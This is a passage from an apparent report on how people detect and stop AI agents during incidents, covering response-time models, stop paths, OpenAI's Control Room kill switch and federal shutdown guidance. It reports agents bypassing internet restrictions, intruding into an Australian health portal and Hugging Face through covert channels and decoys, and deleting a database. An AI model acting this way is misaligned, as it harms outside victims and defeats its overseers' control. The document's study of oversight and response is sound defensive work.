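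A surprised pilot has to give up one explanation of what the aircraft is doing and find another, which takes time and attention when the pilot can least spare them. Landman's group later tested whether training could help by giving 20 pilots practice with control problems. For half of them, the problems varied and came without warning. In a later test with an unexpected fault, this half applied what they had learned better than the others. The groups were small, but the result is a reason to vary incident drills and not announce what has gone wrong.

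In a 2004 study of fatigue by Christopher Landrigan and colleagues, observers followed junior doctors in intensive care. On the traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, the doctors made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 100 on a schedule without those long shifts. Serious diagnostic errors fell by a larger proportion, from 18.6 to 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days. The new schedule also changed staffing and handovers, so sleep may not explain the whole difference. Still, the study is some of the best evidence that tired people misjudge what is wrong, as well as making slips in carrying out a task.

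On-call staff may also have just woken up. In a 2006 study, Adam Wertz and colleagues gave nine volunteers simple sums to do. The volunteers did worse in the first few minutes after waking from a normal night's sleep than at any time in the next 26 hours, which they spent awake. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that an engineer woken by an alert thinks least clearly at the start of the time available to respond. Companies with staff in several time zones can avoid this by sending the first alert to someone who is already at work.

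### The inverted U

Training courses often include a graph shaped like an upside-down U, in which performance rises with arousal up to an ideal level and then falls. The usual source is a 1908 paper by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson on how quickly mice learn. A mouse had to choose a white passage over a black one, and got an electric shock if it chose wrongly. The mice learned faster with stronger shocks when the passages were easy to tell apart, but a moderate shock worked best when the passages looked similar. Yerkes and Dodson used only a few mice at each setting, and the shock punished errors, unlike the stress of an emergency. In 1994 the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen traced how later writers gradually replaced shock with arousal, anxiety or stress, and learning with performance of almost any kind.

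Some evidence supports the broader idea. Robert Wilkinson found in 1963 that loud noise partly restored the performance of people who had gone without sleep, which makes sense if their arousal was below its best level and the noise raised it. But the graph is hard to test, because its supporters can place the peak wherever the results require. A single curve also can't describe the results from Weltman's pressure chamber, where the same fear impaired performance on one task but not another. The graph may be roughly right for some tasks, but it gives no reason to think that a responder at 02:10 needs more pressure, and an analyst can't read an error probability from it.

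### Taking over from automation

Someone who supervises an automatic system has to notice that it needs help, work out what it was doing and then act. Researchers have timed this most often in drivers. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of automated driving and collected 520 average take-over times. The mean of these was about 2.7 seconds, and they ranged from less than one second to nearly twenty. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or doing something else that required them to look away. They were quicker when the situation was urgent, when a sound or vibration warned them, and when they had already taken over in the same experiment.

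In experiments where drivers responded more slowly on average, their response times also varied more. This makes a slow average worse for safety, because some drivers are then very slow. The times themselves don't apply to software failures, because a driver is already seated with the controls in reach, while an on-call engineer may first have to find a laptop.

In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah, systems engineers at George Mason University, compare the time a driver or pilot needs to complete a response with the time before the hazard becomes an accident. The time needed includes detecting the problem, reacting, and waiting for the machine to respond, for example while a car slows down. Of the 48 real crashes they examined, 35 had usable data, and ten of those were rear-end collisions. In three of the ten,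 the driver could have avoided the collision by braking harder. The other seven would have required a deceleration of more than 0.7 g, close to the limit of hard braking, so Sherry and Bashatah class intervention in those cases as impossible.

The data leave out drivers who braked in time, because they had no crash. The figures therefore don't show that people can't intervene in 70 per cent of such emergencies. The cars weren't all driving themselves, either. In the slides' example of a rear-end crash, the only automation listed as active is a collision warning. But the seven cases do show that some accidents can look like human failures until somebody compares the times.

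Sherry and Bashatah also criticise how aviation regulators allow for reaction times. Under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), test pilots wait three seconds in cruise and one second on approach before responding to an autopilot fault, to represent the time an ordinary pilot would take to recognise it. Sherry and Bashatah trace the three-second figure to a document from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, so the delay does not reproduce the surprise an ordinary pilot would feel.

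### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the aircraft pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. On both flights a faulty sensor read much too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined what Boeing had expected pilots to do in that situation. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing made four assumptions, which were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance:

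- Pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- They wouldn't need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce any extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing checked its assessment with pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled, as MCAS would have. The pilots could see a wheel turning beside them, feel the control column getting heavier and watch the nose drop. But Boeing didn't simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots didn't get the other warnings it would set off. From this work, Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

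The real crews got those other warnings before MCAS moved anything. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally means the aircraft is about to stall, and both pilots got alerts that their speed and altitude readings did not match.

Three crews faced this combination, and each responded differently. The first was flying the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. They countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was making them automatically. The captain then switched off the stabiliser's electric motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once. This was a good check, because it showed that the motor was causing the movements. He switched it off again, and the crew flew to their destination trimming by hand. The next day's crew countered the nose-down movements more than twenty times in six minutes, but didn't fully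 counter the last few.

The Ethiopian Airlines crew diagnosed the problem correctly and switched the motor off soon after the second automatic movement. But the nose was still trimmed down, and they couldn't turn the manual wheel. Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, attribute this to the aircraft's high speed, which put a heavy load on the wheel. The crew had left the automatic throttle on. The data are consistent with the pilots having turned the motor back on shortly before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

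The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't properly considered how several simultaneous warnings could affect the pilots' response. It cited NASA research suggesting that competing alerts can exceed a person's mental resources and narrow attention. That explanation is plausible here, but the investigators didn't prove it, and the NTSB said its recommendations did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. Training may explain as much as stress, since Jafarli and Al-Douri report that the Ethiopian crew's limited training on the MAX didn't cover MCAS.

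Jafarli and Al-Douri also estimate that high stress and degraded attention nearly triple the probability that a pilot operates the control column incorrectly, from 0.00029 to 0.0008. These figures come from a model with borrowed base rates and multipliers, not from measurements of pilots, and a single crash can't confirm them. The comparison of what Boeing tested with what the crews experienced is much stronger evidence, and it applies directly to incident drills. A drill that begins with one clear message that the invoice agent is paying bills twice repeats Boeing's mistake. A realistic drill would also include a bank's fraud warning, a string of failed logins and an angry customer on the phone.

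### When the response needs more time than there is

Stress, surprise and fatigue can make a response slower, and they can make it worse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, which regulates US nuclear plants, treats these as separate ways to fail in IDHEAS-ECA, its method for estimating human error probabilities. The probability P_t is the chance that the response needs more time than is available. P_c is the chance that people get it wrong even though they have enough time. The two combine like this:

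overall human error probability = 1 − (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_t)

With a P_c of 0.10 and a P_t of 0.31, the overall probability is about 0.38. The analyst estimates P_t assuming that people work at a normal pace, and includes any extra mistakes caused by hurrying in P_c. Fatigue can affect both probabilities, because tired people may work more slowly and make more errors.

To calculate P_t, the analyst needs to know how much response times vary. Most teams finish in roughly the same time, but a few take very much longer. A lognormal distribution has this shape. It means that the logarithm of the response time follows the familiar bell curve. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared four distributions with the times nuclear operators took to complete their tasks and found that the lognormal fitted best, and NRC staff recommend it for the time required. If the available time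 t is fixed, then

P_t = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

Here m is the median response time, σ (sigma) measures how spread out the times are, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Suppose that responders take a median of 20 minutes to stop the invoice agent, with a sigma of 0.8, and have 30 minutes to do it. ln(30/20) is 0.405, which divided by 0.8 gives 0.507. About 31 per cent of the bell curve lies above that value, so the team is too late almost a third of the time, even though it has 50 per cent more time than the median response takes. The first column of results below uses these values, and each of the other two changes one of them.

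| Time available | Median 20 min, sigma 0.8 | Median 10 min, sigma 0.8 | Median 20 min, sigma 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| 30 minutes | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 10 minutes | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 9 seconds | practically 1 | practically 1 | practically 1 |

The sigma of 0.8 is an assumption. The same study of nuclear operators gives 0.28, but for crews inside a control room. With a median of 20 minutes, one response in twenty takes longer than 32 minutes if sigma is 0.28, and longer than 75 minutes if it is 0.8. NRC warns that 0.28 may be too optimistic for work outside the control room. AI responders may have to log in from home, find a colleague or wait for another company, so a wider spread seems reasonable. Without records of its own drills, though, a company can't tell whether its sigma is 0.5 or 1.0. The choice has a large effect when there is plenty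 of time. With 60 minutes available, the failure probability is about 2,000 times as high with a sigma of 0.8 as with 0.28.

The available time is usually uncertain too. For example, the bank might release the payments a few minutes early. In one of NRC's examples, the required time has a median of 20 minutes and exceeds 24 minutes in one case out of twenty. If exactly 30 minutes are available, P_t is 0.00013. If 30 minutes is only the median of the available time, with a 5 per cent chance of more than 35, P_t is 22 times as high, at 0.0029. A Weibull distribution, another common choice for the available time, gives 0.025. An analyst who reports only one of these numbers overstates the model's precision.

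The required time also has to include the time the response takes to work. For a nuclear crew, it ends when the reactor is cool enough, which is usually long after someone has started the cooling. If the invoice engineer clicks "revoke" and the bank takes four minutes to stop accepting the old credential, those four minutes count, and an agent can make many payments during that time.

### When the stop has to be automatic

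Training can lower the median response time. If drills cut it from 20 minutes to 10, the chance of responding too late when 30 minutes are available falls from 0.31 to 0.08. When only 10 minutes are available, trained responders still have an even chance of being too late. An AI agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds, and with that little time the same training makes no practical difference. To respond within nine seconds 99 per cent of the time with the same sigma, responders would need a median of 1.4 seconds, including the time to notice the alert and log in.

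The lognormal formula also ignores the minimum time any response takes. If opening the laptop, passing the login checks and finding the right page take at least two minutes, P_t is exactly 1 for any shorter window. A company can measure this minimum by timing its fastest engineer as she stops a test agent, with warning that the alert is coming. If harm can happen sooner than that, something other than a person has to stop it.

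The minimum time people need depends on the task, so they can sometimes respond even in a short window. One NRC example applies the time model to a scenario in a confined space with 60 seconds available. A minute may be enough for someone who is already there and only has to recognise danger and leave, but it is unlikely to be enough for an engineer who is asleep.

An automatic control can delay an action and leave the decision to people. Suppose the invoice company holds any unusual batch of payments for an extra hour. People then have 90 minutes to respond instead of 30, and with a median response time of 20 minutes and a sigma of 0.8, the chance of being too late falls from 0.31 to 0.03. That is a bigger improvement than halving the response time, and it doesn't require anyone to think better at two in the morning. The drawback is that genuine urgent payments also wait.

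False stops are the main argument against automatic controls, and a company can estimate their cost. Suppose a monitor raises 300 alerts a year, and one of them is real and would cost $2 million if the company did nothing. Pausing the agent for every customer costs $20,000 each time in late fees and staff work, so stopping on every alert would cost $6 million a year to prevent a $2 million loss. A stop is worth its cost only if the chance that the alert is real is above 20,000/2,000,000, or 1 per cent, and here it's a third of that. If the monitor instead holds payments for one customer, at a cost of $200, 300 stops cost $60,000. These figures are invented, but they show why it is usually better to make an automatic stop narrow and easy to reverse before trying to make the monitor perfect.

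False stops also do indirect harm. In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues gave people alarms of varying reliability, and most participants responded about as often as the alarms were right. If 299 stops out of 300 are false, staff will probably learn to press "resume" without looking, and may do so when the stop is real. The company could reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve a restart, although that person will see the same run of false stops.

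An automatic control can also do harm directly. MCAS, for example, acted on a false reading from a single sensor on both fatal flights, and an aircraft in the air cannot be safely paused the way a payment can be held. Designers of an automatic stop for an AI system need to establish what happens to the rest of the work when the stop triggers. If the invoice agent stops between two payments, the wholesaler can deal with the rest in the morning. If the agent is moving supplier records from one database to another, stopping it halfway could leave both databases wrong, so the control should let the agent finish or undo the current record before cutting off its access.

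## Whether responders can reach and stop the system

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI alert about an agent's internet access reached a human reviewer within 18 minutes, but the agent's training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Someone eventually stopped it by hand. Because most of the delay came after the alert reached the reviewer, a faster monitor would have made little difference.

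The time calculations in the previous section assume that responders who decide to stop a system can do so. Responders need a stop path, which is the set of accounts, networks, tools and permissions they use to halt the system, and someone with the authority to order the stop.

### Five parts of access

A responder has to see what the system is doing. The invoice engineer needs the payment ledger and a record of the agent's actions, and a model developer may also have the reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. These records are unavailable if nobody kept them or if the logging service has failed too, and they are unreliable if the agent was able to alter them. Good visibility also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring used about a fifth as much as the model activity it monitored. People who can't tell how far an incident extends may shut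 down far more than they need to. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) gives this as a reason to assess separately whether people can observe a system and whether they can contain it.

An engineer may be unable to log in because the phone she uses to confirm her identity has a dead battery, or because the service that checks passwords runs on the machines that are failing.

Once the engineer is logged in, her account needs permission for each action she has to take. For example, she may be able to pause the agent but not revoke its bank credential. Saul advises companies to list an agent's means of access beforehand, including API keys (passwords that programs use), service accounts, and delegation tokens, which let one program act on behalf of another. If the engineer revokes the agent's own key but overlooks a delegation token, the agent may still be able to pay invoices.

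Responders need the authority to stop a system as well as the technical access. An engineer may have a working "stop" button and not know whether she is allowed to press it, which seems to be roughly what happened on 20 September. The OpenAI staff who advised against stopping in June had a different problem: they had judged that no stop was needed. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for severe alerts helps with both problems. A smaller company could let any on-call engineer pause any agent for an hour without asking. The commander would then decide whether to extend the pause, which is easier when money is no longer leaving the bank.

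Finally, the stop has to take effect. A server may keep accepting an old credential for a few minutes, payments already in the queue may still go out, or a second copy of the agent may be running somewhere else. The engineer should check that payments have stopped, rather than rely on a message that the agent has stopped.

These parts of access differ a great deal between the three kinds of organisation that an incident can involve.

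| | Model developer | Customer using a hosted model | Outside victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The model's reasoning and actions, if recorded | What its own software recorded, and often no more than a summary of the reasoning | Its own logs |
| Logging in | To its own servers | To its own software and its account with the developer | To its own systems |
| Permission | End a run or withdraw a model | Pause its agent and revoke credentials it issued | Block an account or address, and revoke access it granted |
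| Authority | Over the model and its own tests | Over its own use of the model | None over the agent |
| Taking effect | May depend on an infrastructure supplier | May depend on the developer, a bank or another service | Protects only the victim's own systems |

Even a developer doesn't control everything it depends on. When OpenAI's services had elevated errors in July 2026, the company announced after 73 minutes that it was working on a fix with an outside infrastructure provider. BTW Media, which was following OpenAI's status page, found the incident still unresolved 35 minutes later. OpenAI hadn't named the provider, so customers couldn't tell whether their own backup systems relied on the same one.

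The outside victim is much worse off. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian government health portal without authorisation. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government after another 30 days, on 10 September. The agent's work had presumably ended long before then, but the delay deprived the Australians of the chance to close the security gap early and to examine their logs while the events were recent.

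### When the failure takes away the means of repair

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. During routine maintenance, engineers at the company now called Meta had issued a command to check the capacity of its backbone, the network that joins its data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. An auditing tool should have blocked it but had a bug. The company's DNS servers, which other computers use to find its sites, then stopped announcing their own location, as engineers had set them to do whenever they lost contact with the data centres.

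According to the company's postmortem by Santosh Janardhan, who ran Meta's infrastructure, the repair took so long partly because engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network or the separate emergency one. Without DNS, many of their internal tools for investigating outages didn't work either. Meta had to send people to the buildings, which were hard to enter, and the routers inside were hard to modify even with physical access. Once the backbone was working, engineers restored services gradually because a sudden surge in traffic and electricity use could have caused new failures. They had practised this step in drills, and it went fairly smoothly.

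OpenAI had a similar problem on 11 December 2024. ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the API (the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models) began to fail at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time, and the last of them recovered at 7:38 p.m. OpenAI manages its servers with software called Kubernetes, and engineers send commands through its control plane. That afternoon the company had installed a new service to collect measurements from its servers. The service made thousands of servers send demanding requests to the control plane at once, which overwhelmed it.

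According to OpenAI's postmortem, engineers identified the problem within minutes, but they had to remove the new service through the control plane, which they couldn't access. They tried in parallel to shrink the groups of servers, block other traffic to the control plane, and give it more capacity. Together these measures restored enough control to remove the service. OpenAI said it would build an emergency way for engineers to access the control plane.

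In this case, the engineers diagnosed the problem in minutes but took hours to carry out the fix. An analyst who estimated the required time from how quickly a good engineer can remove a faulty service would have underestimated it by a factor of perhaps fifty. Running agents on Kubernetes adds a further risk, because its servers can continue their existing work for some time after the control plane fails. An agent might therefore keep acting while the engineers had no way to give it an order.

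OpenAI had another long outage on 10 June 2025, when a routine operating system update removed the network routes from some of its servers. OpenAI reports that about 35 per cent of ChatGPT requests failed at the worst point and that full service took 13 hours to return. Engineers who normally log in over the network also cannot reach a server that has no routes.

Responders can also lose access because too many systems need them at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo wrote a few days later that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that requests came in a burst and piled up, so some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo suspended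 the service, had cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed the next day, and Waymo began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would send fewer requests.

Requests back up even when they arrive only slightly faster than responders can answer them. Suppose remote workers can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive. After an hour, 120 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach the front of the queue. On an ordinary day with four requests a minute, the same staff would look more than adequate. An on-call engineer who looks after an invoice agent for several hundred customers faces the same risk, because a faulty model update could affect all of them in the same minute. She needs a way to pause the agent for all customers at once.

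### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a way to stop an experiment that doesn't depend on the experiment's own code. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Raj (2026) explains the stop mechanism in *Stopped in 35 secs*. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identification number. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run. Each time a job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop.

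OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write their own experiments and change them constantly, so a stop function in that code could easily break. There are far fewer engines, and they are much more alike. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the engines don't have to check permission again for each of a huge number of requests. An engine can presumably keep acting on a stored permission for up to 35 seconds after it has been revoked. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

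If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all research requests until it is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. It protects against an attacker or an agent that disables the stop system to carry on, but a fault in Control Room can interrupt all of the company's research. Anyone copying the design should check whether the responders' own AI assistants get permission through the same service, because a fault would then stop those assistants too. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d'IA* adds that OpenAI continuously searches its infrastructure for engines started without the check. Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or the API, for which OpenAI has separate ways to take a model down.

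CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the stop order reaches Control Room. In the September incident, a reviewer who ordered a stop immediately would have cut off the model about 19 minutes after it reached the outside service, instead of nearly three hours after. This assumes that the reviewer knew she could give the order. OpenAI has partly addressed this problem by automating the decision. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a second model watches frontier models during training and can order a stop itself, and Clubic says that this depends on how serious the case is. An automatic order would have stopped the model in the September run after about 16 minutes, most of which was detection.

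Stopping the agent by refusing its next request also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending an email, changing a password or deleting a file. The research job may keep running without the model, so a script the agent started earlier could still finish. An agent can do serious damage in 35 seconds; the one at PocketOS deleted a database in nine. After the model has stopped, responders still have to revoke credentials and look for anything the agent left behind.

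All the performance claims come from OpenAI. No independent organisation has published a test of Control Room, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often staff have used it or how many of the stops were false alarms. The design is sensible, and refusing requests at the engine is a good way to get around unreliable research code. But an analyst shouldn't treat 35 seconds as a measured maximum in an estimate, particularly for a day when OpenAI's network is failing.

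### The federal practices on shutdown, evidence and restart

The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance of October 2026 tells organisations to build ways to block or terminate agents quickly, and to assume that agents will often find and exploit gaps in their controls. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of the guidance, organisations should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for unintended activity. This follows the principle of failing closed, which means that agents shouldn't run when nobody can see what they are doing.

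When something goes wrong, the practices call for automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. The next steps listed by National Law Review include revoking any credentials the agents reached, rebuilding the environments they compromised, and removing hidden communication channels and other ways back in. Pausing similar agents is the advice OpenAI most needed in the summer, when its staff repaired one server while the behaviour continued elsewhere.

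Responders should also keep enough evidence to reconstruct what happened, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), saved versions from earlier in training, the computing environment, network logs, and time-stamped records of reasoning and actions that nobody can alter undetected. The agencies also want records of rejected actions. These are easy to discard because the actions had no effect, but they may show that an agent had been probing for access for days. Investigators may use AI to review the evidence, but people should verify the key facts, and any model that cross-checks them should come from a different family than the one under investigation.

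Stopping an agent can conflict with preserving evidence. Killing its process may erase whatever was in memory, but keeping it running while responders copy the memory gives the agent more time to act. Refusing the agent's requests at the inference engine partly avoids this problem, because the job's files and memory may survive after the model can no longer act. A company that can't do this should decide in advance which incidents are serious enough to justify losing evidence.

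Before a restart, the agencies want organisations to rebuild from versions they have verified, fix or report the weaknesses the agent used, and confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. Senior leaders must find the remaining risk acceptable, and the organisation should record the decision. This gives the authority to restart to people who can be held accountable, although they may also have the most to gain from restarting quickly.

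Restarting a model's training is also difficult, because a model that is penalised each time a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the bad behaviour. The agencies therefore ask for a way to resume training that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. OpenAI abandoned the model from the September incident and planned a new training run. On 1 October, it resumed training its most capable models with their internet access cut off.

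The strongest complaint about the practices comes from the Mitiga executive who wrote the TechRadar column. The document is mainly for those training or evaluating agents, but by his count, none of the outside organisations affected in the recent cases was doing either at the time. Under the practices, developers should revoke credentials they control, which leaves a victim to find and revoke any access in its own systems. The practices also include monitoring of the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but don't mention the identity layer, where systems record which account used which permission. These records matter to a victim because its own systems create them, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of events.

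The agencies do tell developers to notify any party whose systems an agent compromised, even if it wasn't the agent's final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with that party's responders. A victim can also use the ordinary guidance on computer intrusions, but that guidance is of little use if the logs have been deleted. The columnist says organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. A victim that learns of an intrusion after 84 days then has six days to save the first records, and one that learns after four months has already lost them. His recommendation to keep logs for longer seems to be the best of his proposals, because an organisation can do this without anyone's cooperation, whereas a notification clause binds only the companies it has a contract with.

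### Two stop paths that fail together

A fault tree is well suited to analyzing access. It is a diagram that traces a failure back to the smaller failures that could cause it. In the invoice case, the failure at the top is "nobody stops the payments in time". An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough to cause the failure above, and an AND gate joins failures that must all happen to cause it.

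The following inputs are illustrative. Suppose the engineer can't log in 2 per cent of the time, her account lacks a permission she needs 1 per cent of the time, and the stop command has no effect 2 per cent of the time. Any of these blocks her path, so they meet at an OR gate:

chance that the path fails = 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.05

Suppose the wholesaler can also phone its bank to freeze the payments, and that this second path also fails 5 per cent of the time. Payments continue only if both paths fail, so the paths meet at an AND gate. If the failures are independent, the chance that payments continue is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400.

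They probably aren't independent. The wholesaler's phone number may be stored in the software company's customer database, which the engineer can't open when she can't log in. Suppose that a tenth of each path's failures come from causes that disable both. Reliability engineers call such causes common-cause failures, and often describe them with a single number, beta (β), which is the share of a path's failures that it has in common with the others. With p as the chance that one path fails:

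chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007

The result is about 0.7 per cent, nearly three times the figure calculated by assuming independence. Most of it comes from the shared causes, and adding another path does little to reduce that part.

| Share of failures in common | Both of two paths fail | All of three paths fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.48% | 0.26% |
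| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

If a tenth of failures are shared, halving that share reduces the risk slightly more than adding a third stop path does. It may also be cheaper, since keeping a printed list of phone numbers costs almost nothing. Meta had two networks into its data centres, and both were down when it needed the second. Nobody has measured this share, β, for the stop paths of AI systems, so an analyst has to look for shared causes one at a time. Both paths may use the same login service, depend on the same out-of-date instructions, or need the one engineer who knows how the agent works. A stop drill with the normal login switched off would expose some of these causes.

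Authority belongs above the AND gate, because both paths need someone to give the order. If nobody with the authority to order the stop can be reached in time in 3 per cent of incidents, the overall chance of failure is about 3.7 per cent with two paths and 7.9 per cent with one. Even perfect technology would leave the chance of failure at 3 per cent. At that stage, the company would gain more from letting the on-call engineer decide than from further work on its stop paths.

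### Emergency accounts

A common second path is an emergency, or "break-glass", account, which has wide permissions, works when the normal login service doesn't, and stays locked away until needed. The same features would make it just as useful to a thief. The thief could be an AI agent, since OpenAI has found cases of its agents using exposed passwords to get into online services.

A rough calculation, again with invented figures, compares the benefit of an emergency account with the risk of its theft. Suppose the invoice company needs to stop an agent once a year, and a failed stop costs $2 million. If the account reduces the chance of failure from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent, it reduces the expected loss by about $86,000 a year. If a thief could use the account to do $10 million of damage, it is worth having only if the chance of theft is below 0.86 per cent a year. The company might achieve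 that by keeping a physical key in a safe, but it would have great difficulty proving that the chance was so low.

An account that can pause agents and revoke their credentials, but can't read data, start anything or change settings, is much better value. The worst a thief could do with it is cause needless pauses, which cost this company $20,000 each. Even if that happened every year, the account would still save more than it cost. The company should store the account's credential where no agent can read it, and every use should send an alert to several people's phones.

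An account that can only stop the system wouldn't have helped Meta in 2021 or OpenAI in 2024, because their engineers had to change the system to repair it. Repairs require broad access, so it is reasonable to require two people and accept some delay. Janardhan thought Meta's strict security was worth a slower return to service in what he hoped would be a rare event. He was writing about an outage, where the main harm from delay was six hours without Facebook. The same delay would do far more harm if an agent were sending payments, so the company should make it much easier to stop the agent than to change it.

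## How tools help or mislead responders

On Saturday 11 July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were moving through Hugging Face's production systems, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts, but the alerts weren't given enough priority and nobody connected them in time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT company's account of Hugging Face's technical report, lists 7,677 recorded actions for that Saturday and 3,892 for the Sunday, together about two-thirds of the actions Hugging Face recovered from four and a half days. Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' network access on Monday, so the weekend's delay came more from finding out about the intrusion than from stopping it.

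### Alarms and dashboards

An alarm gives a responder a cue, and a dashboard lets her check whether it fits with other evidence. A single weak alert is rarely worth waking someone for, but several together can be. Suppose each of three monitors raises an alert on 5 per cent of ordinary days and on 60 per cent of days with an intrusion, and that one day in a thousand has an intrusion. One alert raises the chance of an intrusion to about 1 per cent. Alerts from all three raise it to 63 per cent if the monitors err independently. An engineer who sees the three alerts on separate screens, each marked "low", can reasonably dismiss each one and still be wrong. The combined alerts are weaker evidence if the monitors share causes of false alarms, such as a software update that sets off all three.

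Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses a language model to sort real signals from the daily noise, and that a combination of signals eventually exposed the intrusion. But METR dates the agents' first successful attack on Hugging Face's servers to the early hours of Saturday, more than two days before the team cut the agents off. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

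Alarms also depend on what their designers thought an attack would look like. As noze describes, the agents used pastebins (sites for sharing text), a service for capturing web requests, and public datasets on Hugging Face itself instead of setting up their own server to send commands from. An alarm that looks for connections to disreputable sites wouldn't react to this traffic.

In a large failure, the opposite problem is common: so many alarms go off that people can't find the important ones. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested remedies in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students. They divided the volunteers into four equal groups:

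- A baseline group saw every alarm and had its procedures on paper.
- An alarm group had software that filtered out the less critical alarms.
- A screen group had the filtered alarms and also read its procedures on screen.
- An AI group had both of these and an AI support system.

The volunteers all dealt with three faults. The hardest was a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms. For 18 minutes, they had to keep the reactor from overheating, until a colleague in the plant had supposedly fixed the cause.

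Filtering made little difference in the two easier scenarios. In the flood, the alarm group let the reactor reach its upper temperature alarm less often than the baseline group did, and kept it under control for longer. The alarm group's longer "response time" is an advantage, because Amazu and colleagues define it as how long the plant survived, though they treat it as a drawback. However, the alarm group set the cooling further from the value in the written procedure. Moving the procedures to the screen made people faster in the easiest scenario but did not significantly improve outcomes during the flood.

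The difference in errors is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers analysed 87 of the 92 volunteers and ran about thirty statistical tests on the baseline and alarm groups alone. With that many tests, one or two would look significant by chance, and the result for errors (p = 0.034) would not be significant after a strict correction. The participants were also students working alone for 18 minutes, so the result may not hold for experienced crews.

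The result makes sense for AI incidents up to a point. If forty customers' alerts have the same cause, the invoice engineer should see one alert that lists the forty customers. But somebody has to decide beforehand which alerts are minor, and they could easily include a stray login to a supplier's portal.

### Records of what an agent did

Once responders know that something is wrong, they need a record of what the agent did. After an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The sandbox ran on a third party's infrastructure, so the best record of the attack was outside Hugging Face's own systems.

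Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agent's logged actions failed. Others were decoys. A responder who reads such a log from top to bottom will spend most of her time on actions that did no harm. She can't just delete the failed ones, though, because they show what the agent was trying to reach.

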